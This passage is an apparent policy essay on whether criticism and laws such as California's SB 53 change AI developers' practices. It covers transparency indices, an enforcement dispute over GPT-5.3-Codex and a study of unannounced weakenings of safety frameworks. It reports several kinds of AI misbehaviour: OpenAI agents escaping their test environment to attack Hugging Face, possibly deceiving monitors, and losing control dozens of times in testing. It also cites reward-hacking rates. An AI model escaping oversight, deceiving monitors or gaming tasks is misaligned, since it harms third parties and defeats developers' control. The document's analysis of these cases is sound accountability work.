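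It isn't clear that OpenAI released everyone. In *OpenAI Fallout*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant pointed out that nobody had confirmed that all former employees received the message, and that anyone still under the contract couldn't say so. There may be an innocent explanation, since the post described the promise as covering agreements that bound only the employee, and some people may have left under agreements that bound both sides. OpenAI could have removed the doubt by publishing the release and the list of exceptions.

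OpenAI's embarrassment also doesn't seem to have ended the practice elsewhere. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies, criticised Meta for its "active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement". Meta must have known what happened to OpenAI. Other companies may have been deterred, but Meta's case shows that a scandal at one developer doesn't automatically change the others.

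### Promises made at the White House

Critics of the exit contract wanted OpenAI to make one specific change, and anyone could check whether it had. The White House asked for much more when it began collecting voluntary commitments from AI companies in July 2023. Sixteen companies eventually promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks and protect their models from theft, but they faced no penalty for breaking these promises.

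Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that the companies had kept their commitments. They turned the eight into 30 yes-or-no questions, searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024, and gave a point only when they found public proof. Companies earned 53 percent of the points on average. OpenAI came first with 25 out of 30, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 4.

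The companies did best on promises that also helped them sell their products. All sixteen reported what their models could do, but only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, and half the companies scored zero on encouraging outsiders to report flaws.

The sixteen companies did worst at showing how they protected their model weights. These are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Eleven companies earned no points. Three met two of the three requirements, and the other two scored lower, so they must have met one each. That makes 8 of 48 possible points, which matches the 17 percent average that Wang and colleagues give in one place but not the 22.9 percent they give in another.

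The highest average, 92 percent, was for labelling images and audio made by AI. However, companies that made no images or audio got full marks. The average among the other eight was 84 percent.

A company could have kept its promises and still scored low, because most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, and a security team may have good reasons not to describe its defences. A high score may reflect things a company was doing before it signed. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that signed that September. Both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring ended, so an extra two months can't explain much of the difference. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers were already doing more of what they promised.

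Nobody had scored the companies before they signed, so there is no earlier score to compare with the 53 percent. The White House could have created a baseline by asking each company to describe its current practice on the day it signed. Wang and colleagues recommend something similar, a public report after six months, partly to show whether companies did anything they wouldn't have done anyway.

### Scoring companies year after year

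The Foundation Model Transparency Index has the earlier scores that the White House study lacked. Researchers, most of them at American universities, have scored AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what the companies disclose. The questions cover how a company built its main model, how the model behaves and how people use it. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the researchers said they wanted to encourage companies to share more, so the index is both a form of public criticism and a measure of the response.

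| Edition | Companies scored | Source of the information | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers searched public material | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies submitted reports | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 7 companies submitted reports, and researchers compiled the other 6 | 41 | 95 |

The average score on the same 100 questions rose by 21 points in seven months. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) suggests that the index, together with other efforts, was driving improvement. That seems right for disclosure. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 questions, in reports they wrote because the researchers asked for them.

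However, some of the rise came from the change in method. In 2023 the researchers could give credit only for information they found in public, but in 2024 companies could supply missing facts directly. Companies had little to lose by revealing some of those facts. For example, several clarified that they didn't use human labour to create their training data.

The average score then fell by 17 points in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), but the scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones because only 9 of the 100 questions stayed the same and 55 were new. The researchers also made some of the old questions harder, because companies had been earning points for useless answers, such as saying that a language model is capable of "text generation".

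The list of companies had also changed. Nine appeared in both 2024 and 2025. The changes that Wan and colleagues report for eight of them average to a fall of about 6 points, and the score of the ninth, AI21 Labs, also fell slightly. The four other companies in the 2025 edition, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged about 22 points. So roughly two-thirds of the apparent drop came from the change in which companies were included.

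Even the 6 points partly reflect harder questions and who answered them. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers compiled. This is partly because a company can reveal facts that no outsider could find, and partly because companies that dislike disclosure don't volunteer to write reports. Anthropic and Mistral both wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. When the researchers showed companies their provisional scores in 2025, the companies' corrections and additions raised those scores by nearly 10 points on average.

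The most reliable evidence of a decline in disclosure comes from answers to questions that hadn't changed. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power, but in 2025 it didn't name a provider. Meta had reported using 16,000 chips of a particular type, but later gave the type and the hours of use without the number. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much data it had trained on. These are minor facts, but the companies had already published them about earlier models, apparently without serious harm.

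A critic could use the index to claim either success or failure, depending on the starting year. Six companies have appeared in all three editions. Their scores all fell between 2024 and 2025, but rose by about 7 points on average between 2023 and 2025. Over that longer period, AI21 Labs gained 41 points and Amazon 27, while OpenAI lost 13 and Meta 23. Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores of the six in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025.

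Some companies explained why they wouldn't answer. Anthropic said 27 times that the information was proprietary and that withholding it protected "competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google argued that competitors could combine figures on computing power with other details to learn how it builds its models. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits give developers a reason not to describe their training data. These companies understand what transparency is but expect to lose something by it, so a low score has to harm them more than disclosure would to get them to disclose.

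IBM seems to benefit from disclosure. Its score rose from 64 to 95 points between 2024 and 2025, and it revealed, for instance, that its model had cost about 10 million dollars to build. Wan and colleagues count IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs as evidence that an index can improve companies' incentives. All three sell mainly to other businesses, which want to know the risks of building a product around another company's model, and IBM uses this in its advertising. The index may have given these companies a convenient way to prove something their customers were already asking about. Amazon also sells to businesses but scored only 39, so having business customers isn't enough to produce a high score.

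By contrast, the biggest American developers took the five places in the middle of the ranking. These were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all belong to an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. If so, using a ranking to put pressure on a small industry has a weakness. A low rank embarrasses a company for disclosing less than its rivals, so if all the companies disclose less, they can keep their places. The earlier payoff example had the same problem, since firms that cut their tests together lost less than a firm that cut them alone.

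A company can also refuse to take part. The researchers contacted 19 companies in 2024 and received 14 reports. In 2025 they contacted 23 and received 7. One company said its team was too busy to take part. The researchers scored six companies without their help, so some could not avoid a bad score by declining. But Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia declined and received no score, which suggests that declining still carries fairly little risk.

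The index also shows that asking companies for information can be enough to prompt disclosure. Wang and colleagues had found that most of the White House signatories published nothing about how they secured their model weights. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their measures, some for the first time because they were asked to for the index. The two groups of companies overlap only partly, so these numbers don't give a rate of improvement. Describing security measures doesn't strengthen them, although a security chief who has to write the description may notice a weakness.

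### Grading safety as well as disclosure

In 2025, critics faulted Google for publishing Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card late, and xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report. A model card describes a model, its limits and how the developer tested it. If the card comes out weeks after the model, customers have to decide whether to rely on the product without it, and outsiders can't object to weak testing before the launch.

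The 2025 Transparency Index supports the general complaint. Twelve of the thirteen companies had published capability test results, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) had tested their models for risks before release and published the results at release. Google did not do both for Gemini 2.5, nor did xAI for Grok 3, the model before Grok 4. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability results help to sell a model, while a published risk could help someone sue.

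The AI Safety Index gives a rough idea of what happened next. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas, including information sharing, and the institute averaged their grades. Google DeepMind and xAI had faced much the same criticism, but Google DeepMind's grade for information sharing rose from C in the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) to B- in the July edition, while xAI's fell from C to D. The grade covers ten indicators, so it can't show whether either company now publishes its safety reports on time.

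Of the eight companies that appeared in both editions, only Meta's overall grade rose. The grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell, and the other three did not change. The comparison with the first edition, in 2024, is more favorable. Anthropic got a C then and the other five companies got a D+ or worse, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. By July 2026 Anthropic had a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a C. But the indicators change between editions, and the scores average seven people's opinions, so small changes don't mean much. Anthropic's change from 2.67 to 2.66 between the winter and the summer is negligible. xAI's drop from 1.17 to 0.65 is more likely to be meaningful.

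The reviewers aren't neutral, and the institute is open about who they are. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of them share serious concerns about advanced AI. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the approach penalises companies that publish their model weights, since customers can add their own safety controls. That is a reasonable objection to a low grade for missing controls, but a weaker defence against the finding that Mistral had no published safety framework.

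The index's specific findings, which anyone can check against the companies' documents, are therefore more useful than its letter grades. The most important is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger threshold, even though critics had pressed them to keep those promises. A unilateral pause was the most demanding thing any of them had promised. Some of the companies cited what competitors might do as a reason for the change.

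The promises might have become even weaker without the criticism. Anthropic and OpenAI both kept some limits on how far they would follow their rivals, and perhaps they would have left these out if nobody had been reading. But there is no unwatched developer to compare them with, and the same argument could be made in defence of criticism however weak the promises became.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". His evidence was that more than half the companies now fill it in, after showing little or no interest at first. Five of the nine did so for the 2026 edition. The other four, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, all received a D- or an F. Answering takes some staff time and lets a company correct mistakes about itself, so even a company with no intention of changing would have reason to do it. Tegmark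 may well be right about the internal discussions, but outsiders would need to see a decision that resulted from one to tell whether the survey has changed what a company does.

### After the attack on Hugging Face

The reviewers stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so their grades don't cover the attack on Hugging Face. The effect of criticism is harder to judge in that episode than in the case of the exit contract, because the criticism came with a real accident, and either could have changed what OpenAI did.

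Before the attack, two employees had warned OpenAI's executives about weak monitoring. In August, after the attack, the company announced that it was rewriting its safety framework. In September Altman promised to let in outside evaluators, and late that month the New York Times published the story of the two employees. OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

The Times story about the ignored warnings can't have caused the August rewrite, because it came out a month later. The private warnings didn't achieve much by themselves either, even though the employees had apparently identified the right problem. Between the warnings and the rewrite, the problem turned into an attack on another company, and people outside OpenAI learned about it.

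OpenAI would probably have done something even if the attack had stayed secret, because a test is of little use if the model can escape the test environment, and few customers want an AI agent that attacks other companies. Developers fix weaknesses without public pressure, as Anthropic and OpenAI did after government testers got around their safeguards in private. However, those repairs were fairly cheap compared with shelving a finished model.

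Unlike a failure that happens entirely inside one developer, this incident was never very likely to stay secret, because the victim was a separate company that could investigate and speak for itself. The incident and the publicity therefore came together, and even a careful timeline cannot completely separate their effects.

Expected regulation is another possible cause, since a company that thinks a law is coming may slow down to look responsible or to have a say in what the law requires. The August rewrite may also have had a cause unrelated to public opinion, because the old rules might soon have required OpenAI to halt Astra's development.

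Internal records would help distinguish these explanations. If engineers restricted the models' internet access within hours of discovering the attack, before any outsider had asked about it, the incident itself was enough. If they waited until journalists called, publicity probably made the difference. New rules that closely followed the wording of a draft law would suggest that regulation prompted them. Another developer that had no such incident but tightened its tests after reading about OpenAI's might have feared being the next company in the news, or it might have learned of a weakness in its own tests. Managers near OSHA's targets could have learned in the same way, and Johnson checked for this by looking at faults that the press releases hadn't mentioned. An investigator could likewise check whether the developer had improved parts of its testing unrelated to the Hugging Face attack.

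OpenAI gave up more in its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra than in its other responses, but the decision applied only to that model, not the whole series. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes tests by the AI safety company Gray Swan in which a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest rate of reward hacking. It exploited loopholes to score well without really doing the task in only 0.8 percent of cases. OpenAI may have used the extra time to improve the model's behaviour, but the article gives no figure for GPT-6.1, so it doesn't show how much better the later model is. Even a model that rarely cheats on a task could break out of a test.

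### Sorting the changes by what they cost

The table sorts the main changes by kind and by their apparent cost to the companies. The costs are rough judgments, since no developer has published figures for them.

| Change | Kind | Cost to the company | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators | Statement, until the evaluators start work | Low so far | Expected regulation, a wish to slow rivals |
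| Companies gave new facts to the 2024 Transparency Index | Statement | Mostly low | Customers' questions, the new reporting method |
| OpenAI ended the threat to vested equity and released most former staff | Policy, and practice if former staff can now speak freely | Low at first, higher if they reveal other problems | Resignations, legal worries |
| OpenAI began to rewrite its safety framework | Policy | Depends on the new text | The attack, Astra's capabilities |
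| Four developers weakened their promises to pause | Policy, against the critics' wishes | Negative, since it removed an expensive duty | Competition |
| OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Practice, for one model | High | The attack, the model's own faults, expected regulation |

The case for crediting publicity is strongest for the change in OpenAI's exit terms, which was quick and specific and required little of the company. The only demanding change in the direction critics wanted came after OpenAI's models had attacked another company, so publicity can get only part of the credit. This fits the evidence from China, where complaints worked well on plants that only had to switch on equipment they already owned. But six changes are far too few to establish a rule, and two of them aren't finished.

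How much a concession harms a developer can also change over time. The new exit terms must have seemed a small concession in May 2024, but they could turn out to be the most harmful item in the table for the developer if former employees expose something serious. The promise to admit evaluators could also become harmful to the developer if one of them objects to a launch.

These cases are a poor sample because they include only criticism that became known. The list leaves out private criticism that worked, such as an engineer persuading her manager to add two weeks to a test, because nobody outside the company hears about it. It also leaves out public criticism that nobody noticed. Journalists are more likely to report that a company has backed down than that it has ignored its critics for another month, which makes public criticism look more effective than it is.

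A fairer test would start with the criticism and then look for changes. It could use the July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, which makes 30 recommendations to the nine companies. Some are too vague to check, such as treating prevention as seriously as detection, but others are quite precise. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group, and wants several companies to publish a safety framework for the first time. A researcher could write down now what would count as following each recommendation, then check all 30 in July 2027 and report which ones the companies followed and which they didn't.

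## What disclosure duties have changed at AI developers

Some of what critics have asked for is now law. Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more ambitious bill in 2024. An analysis by the California State Assembly calls SB 53 "much narrower" than that bill and describes its approach as "very light-touch", relying on transparency to keep developers safe and accountable.

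### What California requires

GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the full text of the act. The act applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including their affiliates' revenue, are "large frontier developers" and have more duties.

| What the developer must supply | Which developers | Who receives it | When |
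|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large only | The public | Review at least once a year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days |
| Transparency report on each new model | All, but only large ones must summarise their risk assessments | The public | No later than the model's release |
| Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | Large only | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses |
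| Report of a critical safety incident | All | The Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority if people are in imminent danger | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

In the framework, the company has to explain how it approaches ten subjects, such as setting danger thresholds, using outside assessors and protecting unreleased models from theft. The act doesn't set the thresholds or specify how long a test should last. But a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, although the act makes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

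So a developer that breaks a promise can now be fined as well as embarrassed, which also gives it a reason to promise less. A developer that promises at least six weeks of testing breaks the law if it stops after five, but it is much harder to show that a developer has broken a promise of "appropriate" testing.

Critics had faulted Google and xAI for late or missing safety reports, and the transparency report addresses that complaint. A large developer must now summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators by the day it releases the model. It doesn't have to say how many days the testers had. It may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

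SB 53 also protects whistleblowers whose jobs involve handling the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that the warning contributed to a dismissal, the developer has to prove that it would have dismissed the person anyway. These provisions don't cover disclosures to journalists, so they wouldn't have protected the eight people who told the Financial Times about OpenAI's shortened tests.

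Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally, and must normally share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If the two OpenAI employees who warned executives about weak monitoring had used such a channel, their warning should have reached the board.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for it, and only large developers are liable. Even the smallest of these takes in about $1.4 million a day, which is more than one maximum fine. A single fine won't persuade a developer to test properly if it expects to lose a week of sales by doing so. Fines for several violations could add up to more, and a company could also lose customers and staff if a court found it had lied about safety, though that depends on how those people react.

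### What counts as an incident

A developer must report four kinds of critical safety incident: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion worth of property, in a single incident.

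The attack on Hugging Face may not fit any of these definitions. Accounts of it mention no deaths, injuries, or property losses near a billion dollars. The provision on deception might apply if the agents deceived OpenAI's monitors, but lawyers could dispute whether that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. So the act may not have required OpenAI to report the best-known AI accident of the year, although OpenAI did announce it.

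The deadline also runs from the day the developer discovers an incident. According to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI has said it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. A developer with poor monitoring will discover fewer incidents and so report fewer. The act partly makes up for this by letting the public report incidents too, so a company attacked by an AI agent could report the attack directly.

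California exempts incident reports, summaries about internal use and whistleblowers' reports from its public records law, so the public can't see them. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual report on incidents, but it will contain only anonymous, combined figures. In December 2026 there was still no official count. The annual figures will eventually show whether reports are becoming more common, but they won't help a customer or an engineer decide which developer to avoid.

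### Europe and New York

Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, drawn up under its AI Act, must disclose some of the information that California requires, but to the EU's AI Office. According to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), they must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months. When they change one, they must give the AI Office the update within five business days, with a changelog stating how and why it changed. California allows 30 days but requires companies to publish the revised framework and the justification.

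Journalists, customers and rivals can read what California requires a company to publish. The AI Office receives every version, so it can compare the texts even if the changelog leaves something out.

The code also requires a company's report on a model to describe how the company uses the model internally, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Charnock and colleagues, who quote this requirement, point out that neither the code nor SB 53 specifies exactly what a company should disclose about internal use.

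New York's RAISE Act will also require reports to regulators. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so any changes it caused by December 2026 must have come from companies preparing for it.

SB 53 is weak on verifying what companies say. It requires large developers to describe their approach to using outside assessors, but it doesn't require a particular test or an outside audit. It also doesn't authorize the Office of Emergency Services to inspect a developer and compare its summaries with its records. A bill before Congress would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

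### The first alleged breach

Five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as able to take on long-running tasks involving research, tool use and complex execution. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore California's new AI safety law, an allegation OpenAI disputes (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The framework required special safeguards for models with High cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. Midas said OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place before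 the release.

OpenAI replied that it needed them only when High cybersecurity risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests and its experts' judgment indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it was relying on substitute tests because it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

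Midas answered that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks on its own, so OpenAI couldn't prove that the new one lacked autonomy. It also argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. The second objection seems stronger, because OpenAI wrote the framework and could have amended it at any time. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, didn't think the wording was ambiguous at all.

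A court might have to decide what the sentence meant. The act's good-faith exception could protect OpenAI's statements about its compliance, but not a failure to follow the framework. If Midas has read the sentence correctly, OpenAI could be liable even though it sincerely read it differently.

The attorney general's office told Nolan it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation, and no public finding or fine seems to have followed by December 2026. The office may have agreed with OpenAI, or it may still be investigating. Its silence limits the effect on other AI developers, who still don't know whether California accepts OpenAI's reading of an unclear promise. When OSHA fined a factory, by contrast, managers nearby could read what the violations were.

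### A lawsuit under older laws

California took much stronger action over the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and, at the end of September 2026, subpoenaed OpenAI for information. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes this as part of a broader inquiry into OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents, alongside the office's monitoring of the industry's compliance with California law. In *Rob Bonta* (Cheng, 2026), the attorney general says his team is also "looking very closely" at Anthropic.

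The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from experimental models and tested them in an environment they could escape from. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had already escaped. No court had ruled on these allegations when the state filed its case.

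The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so a breach of SB 53 could still be part of the state's argument. But if the attack didn't meet the act's definition of an incident, an older law may have been a safer basis for the case.

The older laws also let the state seek more than fines, the only remedy SB 53 offers the attorney general against a developer that breaks its disclosure rules. In this case, Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its business practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

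IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that California wants 2,500 dollars from each defendant for each violation, and that OpenAI told the attorney general it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations against each of the two OpenAI entities in the case, the fines would total only 400,000 dollars. The court could reach a much larger sum by counting violations differently, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably still cost the company more.

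The case also suggests that ten months under SB 53 hadn't given the state the information it needed, since it had to use a subpoena to ask OpenAI detailed questions. Bonta's office says it can't determine the full extent of the problem because OpenAI hasn't answered them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep sharing information with the attorney general. He also said the lawsuit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Outsiders can't yet tell who is right about the unanswered questions.

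### What changed on paper and in practice

SB 53 seems to have changed what companies publish. In December 2025, just before the law took effect, Anthropic issued a Frontier Compliance Framework, in which it now promises to justify any material update within 30 days. Zhu notes that this passage follows the statute almost word for word, so the law is by far the most likely reason for it. xAI revised its framework on 30 December, two days before the law took effect. This was xAI's only sizeable revision in which weakened commitments were a minority, though the timing may be a coincidence.

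A legal minimum can also lead a company to commit to less. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, though it can still hold discussions more often. Microsoft wrote in its changelog that it was adjusting the schedule "to align with regulatory obligations". California law and the European code both call for a yearly review.

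It's much harder to find a test, security measure or release decision that changed because of a disclosure duty. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that OpenAI says it has strengthened safeguards across its research systems, reviewed its models' activity more broadly and notified organisations affected by its agents. If OpenAI's account is accurate, its practices have changed. But the changes came after the attack, and OpenAI would have had good reason to make most of them even without SB 53.

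In September 2026, OpenAI also published a framework for disclosing incidents in which its models misbehave. This too came after the attack. OpenAI promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", which goes further than SB 53's incident rule. Reuters reports that OpenAI and other developers have often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. The new promise will be easier to judge once there is a list of when OpenAI discovered and published each incident.

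A disclosure duty may also have changed decisions without anyone outside the developers noticing. For example, a lawyer might have persuaded a manager to finish an assessment before signing a transparency report. An investigator would need to compare test schedules from 2025 and 2026 to find such cases, but SB 53 doesn't require anyone to publish them.

### Changes the announcements leave out

SB 53 requires developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, but not to list them. To measure how much this omission matters, Zhu collected every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks, along with what each company published about its own revisions. Seven of the developers had at least two numbered or dated versions to compare.

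Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A commitment was any statement that the company will do something, however firmly worded. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold, who carries it out, how strongly it binds the company, what the company discloses or what happens as a result. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn of the change.

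Three examples show how Zhu coded the changes. Meta stated in its changelog that its response to a model at the High level had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", so Zhu counted that change as announced. Google DeepMind had defined one danger level partly by AI progress speeding up to, for example, twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. It replaced this with an unquantified comparison to "historical rates" but announced only that it had sharpened its definitions. That was a partial announcement, because readers would know that definitions had changed but not that this one had become vaguer. OpenAI made its commitment to keep enabling outside research and government access discretionary and did not mention this in any of the twelve items in its changelog, so Zhu counted that change as silent.

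xAI made four of the twelve revisions and published no account of any of them. The other eight contained 392 material changes, of which companies announced 140, partially announced 134 and left out 118. Zhu's strict measure counts partially announced changes as silent, which puts the silent share at 64 percent (252 of 392), while the lenient measure counts only those left out, which puts it at 30 percent (118 of 392).

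| Revision | Published | Material changes | Not clearly identified (strict) | Not identified at all (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | Before 2026 | 79 | 44 (56%) | 12 (15%) |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | Before 2026 | 42 | 24 (57%) | 10 (24%) |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Before 2026 | 32 | 24 (75%) | 13 (41%) |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 2026 | 86 | 58 (67%) | 27 (31%) |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 2026 | 27 | 13 (48%) | 3 (11%) |
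| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 2026 | 81 | 54 (67%) | 34 (42%) |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 2026 | 21 | 18 (86%) | 13 (62%) |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 2026 | 24 | 17 (71%) | 6 (25%) |

Leaving xAI out makes the record look better than it is, and a company shouldn't be able to improve an industry's average by explaining nothing. If xAI's 88 material changes counted as unannounced, the strict figure would be 340 of 480, or 71 percent.

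Long explanations of revisions were not much more complete than short ones. Anthropic's account of its move to version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words but omitted 27 changes. Google DeepMind's account of version 3.1 had only 358 words and the lowest strict rate of the eight revisions. Accounts with more separate items tended to identify more changes, but eight revisions are too few to establish a relationship.

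The rates also depend on how finely one divides a document. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments, and treated a section as announced if the company had announced anything in it, the strict rate fell to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent.

### Which way the commitments moved

Across all twelve framework revisions, 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments (75 percent) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. This figure leaves out 173 new commitments, so it doesn't show that the frameworks became weaker overall. Counting every new commitment as a strengthening would lower the share to about 48 percent. Some of the new commitments require very little of a company, however, so the fairest summary is that companies loosened many old commitments while adding new ones.

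Companies were also less open about changes that weakened their promises than about changes that strengthened them. On the strict measure, 130 of 187 weakenings (70 percent) were silent, compared with 28 of 54 strengthenings (52 percent). The gap appeared in seven of the eight revisions that came with an account, though some of those revisions contained only two or four strengthenings.

On the lenient measure, the gap shrinks to three percentage points, with companies leaving out 33 percent of weakenings and 30 percent of strengthenings completely. They were more likely to mention the subject of a weakening without saying that the promise had become weaker, as Google DeepMind did when it said it had sharpened its definitions.

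Zhu thinks this fits decoupling, since a company that wants to look safe will describe what it has added more readily than what it has relaxed. The study doesn't claim that anyone deliberately hid the changes. Changelog writers may simply be proud of the new measures they worked on.

The coding needs independent confirmation. Zhu, the only author, wrote the rules for classifying changes and settled the disputed cases. Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first round of coding and carried out the checks, although Anthropic's own frameworks were among the documents. No other person coded any of the commitments independently.

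Two Claude models that hadn't done the first round agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material. They agreed much less on whether a company had announced them, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even a tentative conclusion.

The strict figure changed little when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, falling from 67 to 64 percent. The lenient figure fell from 53 to 30 percent because many changes moved from silent to partially announced. A critic can therefore be reasonably confident that companies don't clearly identify most of their material changes, but much less sure how many they leave out altogether.

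### Before and after the law

Across the three revisions before 2026, 92 of 153 material changes (60 percent) were silent on the strict measure, compared with 160 of 239 (67 percent) across the five revisions in 2026. The two groups contain different companies, so the increase doesn't show that SB 53 made companies less open.

OpenAI appears only in the earlier group, and Meta, Microsoft and Naver only in the later one. Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both. Their combined rate was 61 percent (68 of 111) before 2026 and 63 percent (71 of 113) afterwards, so most of the apparent increase came from the change in which companies were revising their frameworks. Although the combined rate barely changed, Anthropic's rose from 56 to 67 percent and Google DeepMind's fell from 75 to 48 percent.

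There is also no control group. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, so companies could have changed their habits before it took effect, and the European code called for changelogs from some of them in the same period. Anthropic's version 3.0 was an unusually large revision that it would have had to explain in any year. Because SB 53 requires a justification for changes rather than a list of them, a company could comply fully without improving its rate.

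The study raises a question about compliance. On 30 June 2026, xAI published a new version with 44 material changes, 24 of which weakened the document. One of these replaced a numerical limit, that a model should be dishonest less than half the time on a particular test, with a general standard of acceptable risk. Zhu found no explanation of the revision. If xAI is a large frontier developer and the revision was a "material modification", it had to publish a justification within 30 days. The act doesn't define that phrase, and Zhu doesn't accuse xAI of breaking the law, but a regulator could settle the question with a letter.

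### Listing every change

Zhu proposes that developers list every material change to a commitment and say whether the change strengthened or weakened it. A redline, a copy of the document that marks every insertion and deletion, would also satisfy the duty.

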